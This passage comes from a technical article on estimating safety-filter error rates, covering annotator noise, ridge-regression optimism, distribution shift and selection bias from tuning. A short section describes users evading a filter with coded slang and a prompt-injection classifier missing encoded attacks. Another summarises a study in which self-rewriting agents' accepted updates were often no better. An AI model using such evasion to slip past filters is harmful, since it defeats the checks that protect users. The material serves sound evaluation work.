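Dropping the contested items would make the variances more equal, but the error rate would describe only the easy cases. Ruiz and Agustoslu (2026), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, compared multimodal language models on social media content. Larger models tended to do best where human annotators agreed, but often did worse than medium-sized models where annotators disagreed. Ruiz and Agustoslu conclude that benchmarks built only on consensus labels can overstate what models can do in content moderation.

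### Estimating the variance of each item

The leverage-weighted formula needs n variances instead of one. They can be estimated by fitting p for each item, for instance with logistic regression, and calculating p(1 − p), but the result depends on how strongly the model is regularised. As with the parametric bootstrap, a model that memorises its labels gives an estimated penalty of zero. Too much regularisation makes the estimated penalty too large. Suppose half of the 180 clear prompts are harmful, with p = 0.99, the other half have p = 0.01, and shrinkage moves every estimate halfway towards 0.5. The estimated variance of each clear prompt is then 0.19 instead of 0.0099. With a leverage of 0.4 on the contested prompts, the estimated penalty is 0.0523, more than twice the correct 0.0217.

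Econometricians often avoid a model of the variances by using squared residuals. Montiel Olea, Strong and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Approximation to the Distribution of the Ridge Regression Estimator*, derive a "sandwich" formula of this kind, which allows both unequal variances and correlated noise. In the notation used here, for independent labels and given inputs, the covariance of the ridge coefficients is

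R M R, with R = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ and M = Σ vᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ

This leads to the parameter-estimation term, which is not the penalty. But the leverage of item i is xᵢᵀRxᵢ, so the penalty is (2/n) trace(RM), and we only need an estimate of M to compute either quantity.

The usual estimate of M replaces each vᵢ with the squared residual, which is least accurate for the items that matter most. At a leverage of 0.4, the fit absorbs 40% of a label's own noise, so only 0.6² = 36% of the variance remains in the squared residual, plus a little noise from other labels. If the model fitted the average labels perfectly, the expected squared residual for a contested prompt would be between 0.09 and 0.15 instead of 0.25. Dividing by 1 − hᵢ, a common adjustment, raises this to between 0.15 and 0.25. The theory behind the approximation also assumes that the true coefficients are close to the values towards which ridge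 regression shrinks them, and that the number of features stays fixed as the number of examples grows, so it offers little assurance for 50 features and 200 prompts.

Misfit, by contrast, inflates squared residuals. If a clearly harmful prompt has p = 0.99 but the model gives it an average score of 0.6, the expected squared distance between a fresh label and that score is 0.0099 + 0.39² = 0.162. Only 0.0099 of this is label noise, and the rest comes from the gap between the model's average score and p. The large residual makes the prompt look contested even though annotators agree about it.

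The same contamination affects estimates of a single σ². Arlot and Bach (2009), in *Data-driven calibration of linear estimators with minimal penalties*, note that even the usual estimate, taken from a very flexible fit, tends to overestimate the error.

They propose a method that doesn't need the bias to be small. For each trial number C, they choose the λ that minimises the training error plus C(2 df − trace(HᵀH))/n, and they raise C gradually from zero. For ridge regression, trace(HᵀH) is Σsⱼ², so by the earlier formula for training error the expected value of this criterion is σ² + bias + (C − σ²)(2 df − trace(HᵀH))/n. While C is below σ², extra flexibility lowers the total, so the minimum is at a fit with a very large df. Once C passes σ², extra flexibility raises the last term, and the chosen df drops suddenly. The value of C at the drop is the estimate of σ². Their proof assumes that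 all the noise comes from one distribution, and the method gives a single number, so it removes the misfit but can't correct for a link between leverage and variance.

### Changing the measure, or asking for more labels

Another way out is to weight the errors. If each squared error counts in proportion to 1/vᵢ, the variance cancels from every term of the penalty:

(2/n) Σ (1/vᵢ) · vᵢhᵢ = 2 df/n

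Luan and colleagues study least-squares models fitted and scored with such weights. In one simulation with 60 observations and 40 candidate features, ignoring the unequal noise when fitting and choosing a model raised the model's error by an average of 12% on the training inputs and 50% on new ones. These figures measure model error, not error in the penalty. To set the weights, Luan and colleagues assume that the noise variances are known or can be obtained from independent data, such as historical records.

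The weighted error would also barely reflect a safety filter's performance on disputed content, because a clear prompt with a variance of 0.0099 would count 25 times as much as a contested one. This weighting may be sensible for fitting the model, but few readers of a transparency report would recognise the result as an error rate.

*Model selection by resampling penalization* (2009) avoids estimating variances altogether. Its method refits the model to random resamples of the training data and measures how much lower the error is on the resample than on the full set. Both its theory and its experiments indicate that this is robust to unequal noise, while a penalty proportional to the number of coefficients can lead to a poor choice of model. The damage isn't inevitable,

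With ridge regression, a small number of second labels can replace all of this. Two independent labels for item i differ with probability 2vᵢ, whatever the model predicts. A developer can therefore estimate the penalty as follows:

1. Draw items at random, with replacement, choosing each with a probability proportional to its leverage.
2. Get a new label for each drawn item from the same pool of annotators.
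3. Multiply the share of new labels that differ from the training labels by df/n.

The result is correct on average, because the expected share of differing labels is Σ(hᵢ/df) · 2vᵢ. In the second row of the table this share is 17.3%, and 0.173 × 25/200 gives 0.0217. With 50 draws, the standard error is about 0.007, so the estimate is rough but would usually be closer to the correct value than the pooled 0.0085. For error counts, the developer would instead relabel the prompts whose own label decides the outcome, which in the earlier example meant only 16 prompts. Neither version requires a model of p or is affected by misfit, but both require the second annotator to work independently of the first.

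### Annotators who label many items

So far each label has had its own noise, but one person usually labels many items, and a strict person is strict about all of them. *Who and What?* (2026) includes a separate baseline for each annotator, as similar studies do, and recommends this even for less subjective tasks. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) models safety ratings with one random effect for the rater and another for the conversation.

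If the labels of items i and j have covariance cᵢⱼ, and Hᵢⱼ is the weight of label j in the score of item i, then

Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) = hᵢvᵢ + Σ Hᵢⱼcᵢⱼ

where the sum runs over all the other items j. The leverage-weighted penalty leaves out the second part.

That part can be much larger than the first. Return to the model that predicts the average label in each group, and suppose that one annotator labels all 20 contested prompts. Half of the annotators in the pool are strict and call each of these prompts harmful with probability 0.8, and the other half are lenient and do so with probability 0.2. Each label still has p = 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, but any two of them now have a covariance of 0.3² = 0.09. The contested prompts' share of the summed covariance rises from 0.25 to

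0.25 + 20 × 19 × (1/20) × 0.09 = 1.96

and the penalty rises from 0.0026 to 0.0197. Collecting more prompts from the same annotator hardly helps. With 400 prompts, 40 of them contested, the penalty would still be 0.0188, because the model learns the annotator's strictness however many examples it has. Ten annotators with two contested prompts each would bring it down to 0.0035. All of these figures are for fresh labels from other annotators. If the same person supplied the fresh labels and was just as strict, the shared part would drop out.

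Safety datasets vary widely in how many items each person labels. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, compare eight that record where raters come from. In DICES-990, a set of chatbot conversations, 119 raters gave 51,300 ratings, or about 430 each. In D3, a set of texts rated for offensiveness, the average was about 36. Age, gender and ethnicity explained an average of only 5.25% of the variance between raters, so balancing the raters on these traits would remove little of the difference between them. Cultural background explained about as much. Saakyan and colleagues nevertheless estimate that roughly 10% of items are culturally sensitive, meaning that a pool without enough cultural variety would probably label them safe although one cultural group finds them unsafe. For these items, p depends on who is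 in the pool.

Whether shared noise affects the fit also depends on how prompts are assigned to annotators. In *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples*, Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024) study ridge regression with many features and many examples, both normally distributed with mean zero, and find that correlated noise changes the error on new inputs only if the inputs are correlated too. If annotators receive random mixtures of prompts, their habits are only weakly related to the features, and most of the shared noise averages out. An intercept is an exception because it takes the same value for every prompt, so it picks up the annotators' average strictness.

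Random assignment isn't always possible. In CulturalFrames, another of the eight datasets, raters from each culture judged their own set of items. Any feature that reveals the culture, such as the language or a place name, would let a model learn the strictness of that culture's raters as if it were a property of the content.

Atanasov and colleagues also show that generalised cross-validation, a standard correction that multiplies the training error by a factor based on df, fails when examples are correlated. Their replacement, CorrGCV, works if the noise is correlated across examples in the same way as the inputs. They find that otherwise no correction of this type works unless the noise level is known. The condition is plausible for a time series, where neighbouring days tend to have both similar inputs and similar noise. It may not hold for annotated prompts, because two unrelated prompts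 can have correlated label noise if the same strict annotator labelled both.

The remaining option is to estimate the covariances cᵢⱼ from a model with a baseline for each rater and put them into the formula above. This requires knowing who gave each label, which not every dataset records. NLPositionality, which covers hate speech, has only session numbers, and one person may have had several sessions.

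## From the same inputs to new inputs

Every correction so far estimates same-input error, the error rate a filter would have if annotators labelled the training prompts again and it were scored on the new labels. Once a filter is in use, people mostly type prompts that weren't in its training data, so the rate that matters to them is new-input error, which the covariance penalty doesn't estimate.

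### Labels without noise

The gap is easiest to see when the labels contain no noise. Suppose a company's policy counts a prompt as harmful if and only if it requests instructions for making a substance on a published list, and the annotators apply this rule without mistakes. Labelling the same prompts again would produce the same labels. A label that never varies has zero covariance with any other quantity, so the covariance penalty is zero for every fitting method.

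This is the right answer for same-input error. A lookup table that stores these labels has 0% training error and would have 0% error on a second round too. But it is still wrong on about half of new prompts, as in the first section.

Not every memorising classifier fails like this. Suppose a single feature, spread evenly between 0 and 1, describes each prompt, and the policy flags everything above 0.5. A filter that copies the label of the nearest of 100 training prompts makes mistakes only in the small gap around 0.5 where it has no examples. On average it gets about 0.5% of new prompts wrong. Its training error and its penalty are both zero, just like the lookup table's, so the corrected error is 0% for two filters whose real error rates differ by a factor of 100. What separates them is how they treat prompts that lie between the training examples, and the penalty contains no information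 about that. (Large networks that fit every training label raise the same problem.)

### Excess bias and excess variance

In *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, Saharon Rosset and Ryan Tibshirani split the missing part of the correction in two. Fix an input and imagine many rounds of labelling and refitting. The bias at that input is the distance between the average prediction and the average label f(x), and the variance measures how much the prediction changes from round to round. Average the squared bias over new inputs, subtract its average over the training inputs, and the result is the excess bias. The excess variance is the same difference for the variance. Then

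new-input optimism = same-input optimism + excess bias + excess variance

Label noise doesn't appear in the two extra terms, because new inputs from the same source have on average the same noise as the training inputs.

The lookup table from the first section, with one label in ten wrong, shows both terms at work:

| | Training prompts | New prompts | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
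| Squared bias | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Variance | 0.09 | 0 | −0.09 |
| Error | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

On a training prompt, the table's answer is right on average but varies with the noisy label, so it has variance and no bias. On a new prompt, the answer is always 0 while the average label is 0.9 or 0.1, so the squared bias is 0.81 or 0.01, which averages 0.41. The variance is zero because the training labels don't affect the answer. With exact labels, the noise and the variance are zero in both columns, and the whole 50% is excess bias.

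For rules that average the labels of the k nearest training prompts, Rosset and Tibshirani prove that the excess variance is zero, because every prediction averages k labels wherever the input lies. The excess bias arises because a training prompt is its own nearest neighbour. With k = 5, one of the five labels belongs to the prompt itself and adds no bias, so the squared bias is (4/5)² = 0.64 times that of a four-neighbour rule at a new prompt. With k = 1, the rule has no bias on training prompts, so all of its bias on new prompts is excess bias.

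Earlier, the covariance penalty for ridge regression needed no bias term because the training error and the same-input error contained the same bias, which cancelled. The bias is different at new inputs, so it no longer cancels.

### Least squares when the linear model is right

If a weighted sum of the features reproduces f exactly, least squares has no bias anywhere and only the excess variance remains. Rosset and Tibshirani prove that for least squares this excess variance is never negative. A model with one feature shows why. Its estimated coefficient has variance σ²/S, where S is the sum of the squared feature values in the training set, so a training set with a small S gives a poor estimate. The poor estimate has little effect on predictions at the training inputs, which are also small, but it has more effect at new inputs, which have their usual size. Suppose S is equally likely to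 be 50 or 150. The average of 1/S is then 0.0133, compared with 0.01 if S were always 100, so the variance of the predictions is a third higher on new inputs than on the training inputs.

For normally distributed features there is an exact formula:

excess variance = (σ²p/n) · (p + 1)/(n − p − 1)

It holds however the features are correlated, and even when the linear model is wrong. With 100 training examples and a correct linear model, the optimism in multiples of σ² is as follows.

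| Features | Same-input optimism | Excess variance | New-input optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.52 |
| 90 | 1.80 | 9.10 | 10.90 |

With 50 features, the training error is 0.50σ² and Mallows's correction raises it to 1.50σ², but the error on new inputs is 2.02σ². With 90 features, the correction misses most of the optimism.

The gap between same-input and new-input error shrinks quickly with more data. In the earlier example with 200 prompts and 50 features, least squares had a same-input error of 0.1125. If the features were normal, the new-input error would be 0.1202. With 10,000 prompts and the same 50 features, the excess variance would be about 0.00003σ², compared with a penalty of 0.01σ².

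Rosset and Tibshirani point out that this is typical. When a method converges to f as the data grow, general theory suggests that the two errors differ by at most the order of the bias and variance, which is small compared with σ². A developer with a simple model and plenty of noisy labels can therefore treat same-input error as a reasonable estimate of new-input error, provided the new inputs come from the same source as the training inputs. The argument doesn't help with memorising classifiers. It also fails when the labels are exact, because σ² is then zero and the difference can't be small compared with it.

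The formula for excess variance also holds approximately in large samples for many other distributions, but not all. In simulations with 100 examples and 50 features, it was very accurate for evenly spread features and clearly too low for heavy-tailed ones. Heavy-tailed features take extreme values more often than normally distributed ones. Counts of threatening words are probably heavy-tailed, since most prompts contain none and a few contain many.

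### When the linear model is wrong

Rosset and Tibshirani add the excess variance to Mallows's correction and call the result RCp. It assumes that σ² is known and that there is no bias. They tested it on data where the average label was the sum of the features, and on data where it was proportional to the sum of the features' absolute values, which a weighted sum of the features can't fit.

RCp was by far the most accurate estimate of new-input error when the linear model was correct. Even with heavy-tailed features, its mean squared error was only a fifth to a third of the other methods'. When the model was wrong, RCp was the least accurate, and its mean squared error reached about ten times that of leave-one-out cross-validation, which scores each example with a model fitted to all the others. RCp has no term for the excess bias, which was larger in these simulations than the bias on the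 training inputs.

Oddly, a version that doesn't know σ² did much better. It estimates the noise variance from the residuals, which amounts to multiplying the training error by

n(n − 1)/((n − p)(n − p − 1))

With 100 examples and 50 features, this factor is 4.04. If the linear model is right, 4.04 × 0.50σ² gives the correct 2.02σ². If it is wrong, the residuals also contain misfit, which the factor enlarges too. The factor therefore roughly corrects for excess bias, though it wasn't designed to, and in most of the simulations it matched or slightly beat leave-one-out. Using it implicitly assumes that the excess bias is about three times the bias on the training inputs, and Rosset and Tibshirani see no reason for this ratio to hold in general. In one setting, with ten normal features and extreme misfit, the correction failed noticeably. It also fails for a classifier that memorises its training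 data, because any multiple of a zero training error is still zero.

Luo and Zhu (2025), in *Asymptotic Optimism of Random-Design Linear and Kernel Regression Models*, give a formula for least squares that includes the misfit. Let r be the distance between a label and the best linear prediction, the one that unlimited data would give, and let Σ be the average of xxᵀ. For large n,

new-input optimism ≈ (2/n) · E[r² · xᵀΣ⁻¹x]

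The quantity xᵀΣ⁻¹x/n is approximately the leverage of an input at x, so the formula is close to the leverage-weighted penalty for unequal noise, with r² in place of the noise variance. A developer estimating same-input error had to remove misfit from the squared residuals, but misfit belongs in the formula for new-input error because a flexible fit moves towards whatever pattern the training inputs happen to show, whether that pattern comes from noise or from the shape of f.

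One of Luo and Zhu's examples shows how much this can add. The input x is standard normal, the average label is zero when x is negative and equals x when x is positive, and the model is a straight line through the origin. The formula gives an optimism of (2σ² + 1.5)/n, of which the covariance penalty accounts for only 2σ²/n. That is less than an eighth of the total when σ² = 0.1, and zero when the labels are exact.

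The shortfall is small here in absolute terms. With 1,000 examples, the optimism is 0.0017, while the line's error is about 0.35, most of it misfit already included in the training error. Excess bias becomes a serious problem when a model is so flexible that its misfit doesn't show up on the training inputs. The formula doesn't cover that case well because it keeps the number of features fixed while n grows, which makes the excess variance too small to appear. For a correct linear model with 100 examples and 50 features, the formula would give an optimism of 1.00σ² instead of 1.52σ².

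### What ridge regression changes

Ridge regression makes the penalty smaller, but it brings back excess bias even when the linear model is right. It shrinks the weight on a feature combination too much if the combination happens to vary little in the training set, which adds little error on the training inputs but more on new ones.

Rosset and Tibshirani prove that the excess bias of ridge regression is never negative for a fixed λ. Suppose we fit one model to the average labels of the training inputs and another to the average labels of a second set of inputs from the same source. The second model minimises squared error plus λ times the squared coefficients on the second set, so the first model's total there is at least as high. On average, the second model's total on its own set equals the first model's total on the training set. The first model's λ term is the same on both sets and cancels,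 so its squared bias is at least as large on new inputs as on the training inputs.

The same argument with actual labels instead of average ones shows that new-input error can't be lower than the expected training error, however large λ is. Luo and Zhu say that optimism can be negative for regularised models, but their formulas for ridge and kernel ridge regression (a related method that uses similarities between inputs) include the penalty on the coefficients in the training error, so the negative values don't mean that a ridge model does better on new inputs than on its own training labels.

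The excess variance, on the other hand, can change sign. When λ is very large, the score of an input x is close to

(1/λ) Σ (x·xₖ) yₖ

so the label of training input k has a weight proportional to x·xₖ. For a training input, one of these products is that of the input with itself, which is usually much larger than the rest. That extra weight on its own noisy label makes its score vary more. A new input has no label of its own in the training set, so its score varies less.

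Rosset and Tibshirani simulated this with 300 training examples, 100 independent standard normal features and labels that were pure noise. For a new input, the squares of its 300 products with the training inputs add up to 30,000 on average. For a training input, they add up to 40,100, with 29,900 from its products with the other 299 inputs and 10,200 from its product with itself. The ratio of the two variances should therefore approach 30,000/40,100, or about 0.75, as λ grows, and in the simulation it did. At λ = 0, the ratio is about 1.51 according to the formula for least squares. The ratio fell below 1 at a λ of about 250. There was no bias because the labels contained no signal, so above that value the error on new inputs was lower than the error on the training inputs with fresh labels.

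This result is surprising, but the effect is small. At λ = 10,000, the two variances are about 0.0003 and 0.0004, while the covariance penalty is about 0.019. Leaving out the excess variance would make the corrected error only 0.0001 too high.

The advantage can be larger when λ is chosen separately to minimise each kind of error. *On Ridge Estimation in High-dimensional Rotationally Sparse Linear Regression* (Liang and Tan, 2024) studies data with very many features in which a few high-variance combinations carry nearly all the signal. It finds that, leaving out label noise, the lowest achievable error on new inputs can be far below that on the training inputs. It attributes the difference to the variance, which agrees with the simulation. The proof assumes a correct linear model, and a filter's real error rate also includes label noise, which would make the two rates look more alike.

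So same-input error isn't guaranteed to be a lower limit for new-input error. But for a filter with moderate λ and an imperfect set of features, the excess bias is likely to outweigh a slightly negative excess variance, which would make the covariance penalty too small.

Unlabelled prompts can help with one of the two terms. For a fixed λ and independent, equally noisy labels, the variance of a ridge score at any input x is

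σ² xᵀRXᵀXRx, with R = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹

This contains no label for x. A developer with a log of real users' prompts could average it over the log and subtract its average over the training prompts, which gives the excess variance without assuming normal features. Rosset and Tibshirani suggest using unlabelled inputs in this way. The excess bias depends on the values of f at the new prompts, and learning those values requires labels.

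### Inputs from a different source

New-input error is still defined for new prompts that come from the same source as the training prompts. Grigoryeva and Ortega give an example where the sources differ, in which they fit polynomials to an exponential curve. When training and test inputs both lay between −1 and 1, the best degree was 9. When they moved the test inputs to between 1 and 2 and left the training range unchanged, the test error was much higher and the best degree fell to 4. The second run also used 30 training points instead of 20 and a slightly larger penalty strength.

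High powers of x explain much of this. Between −1 and 1, x⁹ is never larger than 1 in size, so an error in its coefficient has little effect on the prediction. At x = 2, x⁹ is 512, while x⁴ is only 16. The training error kept falling as the degree rose, as before, so it did not reveal the problem.

The covariance penalty would not have shown this either, because it depends only on the training inputs, λ and the label noise. Grigoryeva and Ortega's formula for test error requires the means and variances of the test inputs and labels, and the covariances between them. Grigoryeva and Ortega could calculate these because they had chosen the curve and the interval themselves.

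*Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) distinguishes two ways the data can change. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relationship between inputs and labels does not, as when a filter built for adults starts to receive prompts from schoolchildren. Under regression shift, the inputs stay the same but the relationship changes, as when a company tightens its policy. The paper's formula for the error of ridge regression, which applies when there are many features and many examples, includes the new coefficients, the new noise variance and the covariances of the new inputs, none of which can be calculated from the training set.

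A shift can even make shrinking the coefficients the wrong choice. Patil and colleagues prove that, without a shift, the best λ is positive whenever there are fewer features than examples. With a regression shift, the best λ can be negative, which means that the fit should enlarge its coefficients. Suppose a feature has a true coefficient of 0.5 in the training data and 0.8 in use. Shrinking the estimate moves it further from 0.8, but someone with only the training data would have no reason not to shrink it.

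### Users who try to avoid the filter

People who want harmful answers have a reason to cause such a shift. Suppose a filter counts threatening words, and some users learn to replace those words with coded slang. In terms of the full text, this looks like covariate shift, because the policy hasn't changed and a human reader who knows the slang would still label the prompts harmful. But the filter uses only the word count, and prompts with a count of zero are now harmful more often than before, so the relationship between the filter's input and the label has changed.

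Covariate shift has a partial remedy. If a developer knows that a type of prompt will be twice as common in use as in training, they can count errors on that type double. This works only if the relationship between features and labels stays the same and the training set contains some examples of each type. If the training set contains no coded slang, for example, reweighting cannot account for errors on it.

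Two hypothetical platforms fit the same filter to the same labelled prompts. Both start with the rates in the first section's invented table, where the filter catches 80 of 100 harmful prompts. On one platform, users write as before and the miss rate stays at 20%. On the other, users rewrite half of those 80 prompts and the new versions get through, so the miss rate rises to 60%. The false-alarm rate is 5% on both platforms.

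The two platforms have identical training data, so any correction that uses only that data gives both the same answer, which must be wrong for at least one of them. This includes the covariance penalty, with or without terms for excess bias and variance. Larger training sets from the same source wouldn't help. The prompts are rewritten in response to the filter's decisions, so many of them don't exist until the filter is in use, and a different filter would lead to different ones.

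How much a filter's performance falls depends on how well its features still work after the text is rewritten. A language model may recognise slang that a word count misses, but Akhi's prompt-injection classifier, a fine-tuned language model, missed most of the encoded or scrambled attacks, which were new to it.

To detect the change, the second platform would have to label prompts that arrived after launch, including ones the filter let through. In the invented example, 60 of the 915 unflagged prompts are now harmful, up from 20 of 875. A random sample of 300 unflagged prompts would contain about 20 harmful ones instead of about 7.

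## Choosing the penalty strength or threshold on the same data

A corrected error rate can be too low even if users never change what they type. The covariance penalty formulas treat the penalty strength λ and the threshold as fixed before the developer looks at any labels. In practice, developers try several values and keep the one with the best result, often on the same examples they use for the reported error rate. This choice is a form of fitting that the usual penalty doesn't include.

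### How a tuned λ adds to the covariance

With a fixed λ, the label of prompt i moves its own score by the leverage hᵢ. If the developer chooses λ from the labels, the label also changes λ, and the new λ changes the score. When the chosen value λ̂ varies smoothly with the labels, the chain rule gives

∂ŷᵢ/∂yᵢ = hᵢ + (∂ŷᵢ/∂λ) · (∂λ̂/∂yᵢ)

The trace of the hat matrix includes only the leverages and omits the remaining terms, which usually have a positive sum. When label noise happens to correlate with the features, the pattern in the labels looks stronger than it is, so the developer picks a smaller λ and the model fits that noise more closely.

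Efron's identity still holds when the fitting method includes the choice of λ, but the trace no longer gives the whole covariance.

Suppose the developer computes the corrected error (training error plus penalty) for every λ and keeps the lowest. Each corrected error is right on average for its own λ, but the lowest of them is not. Say that two settings both have a same-input error of 0.11, and that each corrected error comes out as 0.10 or 0.12 with equal probability, independently of the other. The lower of the two is 0.10 three times out of four, so it averages 0.105, while the filter the developer keeps still has an error of 0.11. Tibshirani and Rosset define this gap in *Excess Optimism*:

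excess optimism = same-input error of the tuned method − expected value of the lowest corrected error

The excess optimism here is 0.005. It equals 2σ² times the "excess degrees of freedom", the part of the covariance that the formula for a fixed setting leaves out. Tibshirani and Rosset sum the errors over all n observations, so their figures must be divided by n to give an average per prompt.

Excess optimism also limits how much a developer can lose by tuning. For the best fixed λ, the corrected error is right on average, and the lowest corrected error is never above it. The expected minimum is therefore at most the error of the best fixed λ, which means that

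error of the tuned method ≤ error of the best fixed λ + excess optimism

If the excess optimism is small, the reported error is about right and the chosen λ is nearly as good as the best one.

### How large the excess is

The effect is smallest when the developer tunes a single number that shrinks the whole least-squares fit by the same factor. Ridge regression does this when the features are uncorrelated and equally spread, as in the earlier example with 200 prompts, 50 features and a noise variance of 0.09. Let L be the sum of the squared least-squares scores. The λ with the lowest corrected error is then

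λ̂ = 200 · 50σ²/(L − 50σ²)

or infinite if L is 50σ² or less. For normally distributed noise with a known σ², the excess degrees of freedom are the average of 100σ²/L over the cases where λ̂ is finite. This can't exceed 2.

In the example, the average labels contribute 200 × 0.16 = 32 to L and the noise adds about 4.5. The chosen λ is therefore about 28, and the excess degrees of freedom are about 0.25. The excess optimism is 0.0002 per prompt, compared with a covariance penalty of about 0.04. These figures are approximate because the labels are 0 or 1 instead of normally distributed, but they suggest that tuning λ did almost no harm.

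Other methods give the developer more to choose from.

| What the developer tunes | Excess degrees of freedom | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| One shrinkage factor | at most 2 | any signal |
| How many features to keep, in a fixed order | below 10 | no signal |
| Which of p features to keep | about 0.42p | no signal, a rough calculation by Leo Breiman |
| The cut-off in soft-thresholding | grows roughly with log n | simulations |

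Soft-thresholding moves every value towards zero by the same amount and stops at zero. The limit of 10 in the second row is surprising because it holds for any number of features. With a free choice among 50 features, Breiman's figure gives an excess optimism of 42σ², or 0.019 per prompt in the example. That is more than 40% of the ordinary penalty for least squares on all 50. The proven limits for feature selection are much looser when the features do carry a signal.

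The table omits ridge regression with ordinary, correlated features because Tibshirani and Rosset left that case unsolved. The corrected error can have two low points as λ varies. A tiny change in one label can then make λ̂ jump from one to the other, and Stein's formula doesn't account for jumps, as with hard thresholds. Tibshirani and Rosset derive an expression for the case without jumps but warn that it may lack important terms. The definition and the inequality also apply to error counts, but without any limit on the size of the excess.

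### Estimating it with a bootstrap

Tibshirani and Rosset therefore suggest a parametric bootstrap like Efron's, except that the developer chooses the setting again for each set of artificial labels before refitting. Dividing the summed covariance by σ² gives the total degrees of freedom. To estimate the excess, the developer subtracts the average degrees of freedom that the usual formula gives at the chosen settings. This works even if a small change in the labels makes the chosen setting jump.

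Tibshirani and Rosset tested the bootstrap in simulations with between 10 and 5,000 observations and an equal number of unknown averages. With many observations and a weak signal, the bootstrap greatly underestimated the total degrees of freedom. The average from the usual formula was too low by a similar amount, so the difference between the two was still fairly accurate. This difference tended to be too small when there was a signal to find.

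For a yes-or-no filter, Efron's bootstrap and label flipping both work if every refit includes a new choice of λ. The shortcut that adds hᵢ to a score does not, because each flip can change λ and with it every leverage. (Nested cross-validation repeats the choice in a similar way, but on held-out data.)

### Setting a threshold to meet a target

Developers often choose the threshold to meet a target, such as a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. Suppose a developer has fitted a filter to other data and has 100 harmless and 100 harmful items for setting the threshold. The developer lowers the threshold as far as possible without flagging more than five harmless items, then reports both error rates on the same 200 items.

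The threshold is set to flag 5 of the 100 harmless items, so the reported false-alarm rate is always 5%. The threshold lies just above the sixth-highest harmless score, and a new harmless item scores higher than that with probability 6/101, so the true rate averages 5.9%. Its standard deviation across sets of 100 harmless items is about 2.3 percentage points. With 1,000 harmless items and 50 flags, the average would be 5.1%.

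The miss rate does not have this bias, because only the harmless items' scores determined the threshold. The harmful items are therefore as useful as new data for evaluating the threshold.

This changes if the harmful items also influence the threshold, as they do under the Toxigen rule that maximises the sum of the share of harmful items flagged and the share of harmless items passed. A filter that assigns scores at random has a true sum of 100% at any threshold. If the threshold is chosen to maximise the sum on 100 harmful and 100 harmless items, the sum on those same items averages 108.4%. The overestimate would be smaller for a good filter, because only a few thresholds come close to the best one.

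Both rates are also too low if the developer fitted the filter to the same items. In the ridge example with λ = 200, the average leverage is 0.125. At that leverage, an item that would score 0.6 if the fit ignored its label scores 0.525 when its label is "harmless" and 0.65 when it is "harmful". A threshold that flags 5% of the harmless training items will therefore flag more than 5% of new ones, and it will miss a larger share of new harmful items than it missed in training.

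### Picking the best of many prompts or checkpoints

Developers also choose between whole filters. They compare versions of a model saved at different points in training (checkpoints), or different wordings of the instructions that tell a language model what to flag, and publish the score of the best version.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, isolated this effect in a simulation. They compared two systems whose versions all had the same true accuracy of about 0.596. System A had between 3 and 50 versions, while system B had only three. They scored the versions on the same 500 test items and reported each system's best score.

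| Versions tried by A | A's best score minus true accuracy | How often A's best score beat B's |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 points | 48.3% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 62.1% |
| 10 | 3.1 | 76.4% |
| 20 | 3.7 | 86.3% |
| 50 | 4.0 | 94.0% |

A ranking of the two systems would mostly have reflected how many versions each had tried. In a related simulation with 50 equally accurate versions, a conventional 95% confidence interval around the highest score contained the true accuracy only 49.3% of the time.

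For H versions (a count here, not the hat matrix) and M items, the bias grows roughly as

σ · √(2 log H) / √M

where σ is the standard deviation of the result on one item. With an accuracy of 0.596, σ is √(0.596 × 0.404) = 0.491. For 100 versions and 500 items, the formula gives 0.491 × 3.03/22.4, or about 6.7 points.

That estimate is too high, because √(2 log H) is an upper limit on the expected maximum of H independent standard normal values. For 100 values, the limit is 3.03 but the expected maximum is 2.51, which lowers the estimated bias to 5.5 points. The versions also share their test items, so a set with many easy items raises all the scores together and doesn't help any one version to win. Allowing for this, with the spread of difficulty in the simulation, lowers the estimate to about 4.8 points.

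Real candidates differ in quality and often make the same mistakes, which can make the bias much smaller. Zhang and colleagues also tuned prompts for 11 language models on mathematics and law questions, kept six or ten candidates per search, and scored them on more than 1,000 separate items. The winner's reported score differed from its target on fresh data by an average of 0.22 points. Their own method repeatedly splits the items, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them. It did no better, with an average difference of 0.24 points. In the simulation with equal versions, it had stayed within 0.3 points of the truth.

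The same arithmetic applies to a filter, but M is the number of harmful items when the developer measures the miss rate, and that number is often small. Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints on 100 harmful prompts, and each has a true miss rate of 20%. If their mistakes were independent, the best checkpoint would appear to miss about 13%. Checkpoints from one training run rarely make independent mistakes. If they all agree on 90 of the prompts and decide the other ten at random, the best one would appear to miss about 17%.

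If the developer also fitted the filter to the test items, the ordinary optimism comes on top.

### Reusing validation data over many rounds

A team that updates its filter every month may test each new version on the same validation set and keep it only if the score goes up, so the current version always has the highest score so far. If no update makes a real difference and the team ignores the results when writing the next one, 20 months of updates give the same bias as picking the best of 21 versions at once. If the team studies the missed prompts and adds training examples that resemble them, the score can rise much further without a matching improvement on other prompts.

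*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) studies this kind of loop in AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory and tools. A simple rule accepted every new version that scored higher than the current one on validation tasks. On average across three benchmarks and two language models, 45.59% of the accepted versions were no better than the ones they replaced.

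Their alternative accepts a version only when the evidence passes a statistical test, and it limits the expected share of bad acceptances over all rounds. It also requires stronger evidence when a task is likely to have appeared in earlier rounds. This reduced the share to 2.78%, and the agents still scored higher in the end than under the other statistical rules in the comparison. The guarantee assumes that reuse inflates the results by no more than an amount the user sets.

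The 45.59% reflects chance as well as reuse, because a version exactly as good as the current one would score higher nearly half the time even on fresh tasks. Gao and colleagues also count wrong acceptances, not how many points too high a score is, so a filter's developer can't use their figure to correct a published error rate. Their result is more relevant to the monthly decision about whether to replace the filter.

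### Splitting only part of the pipeline

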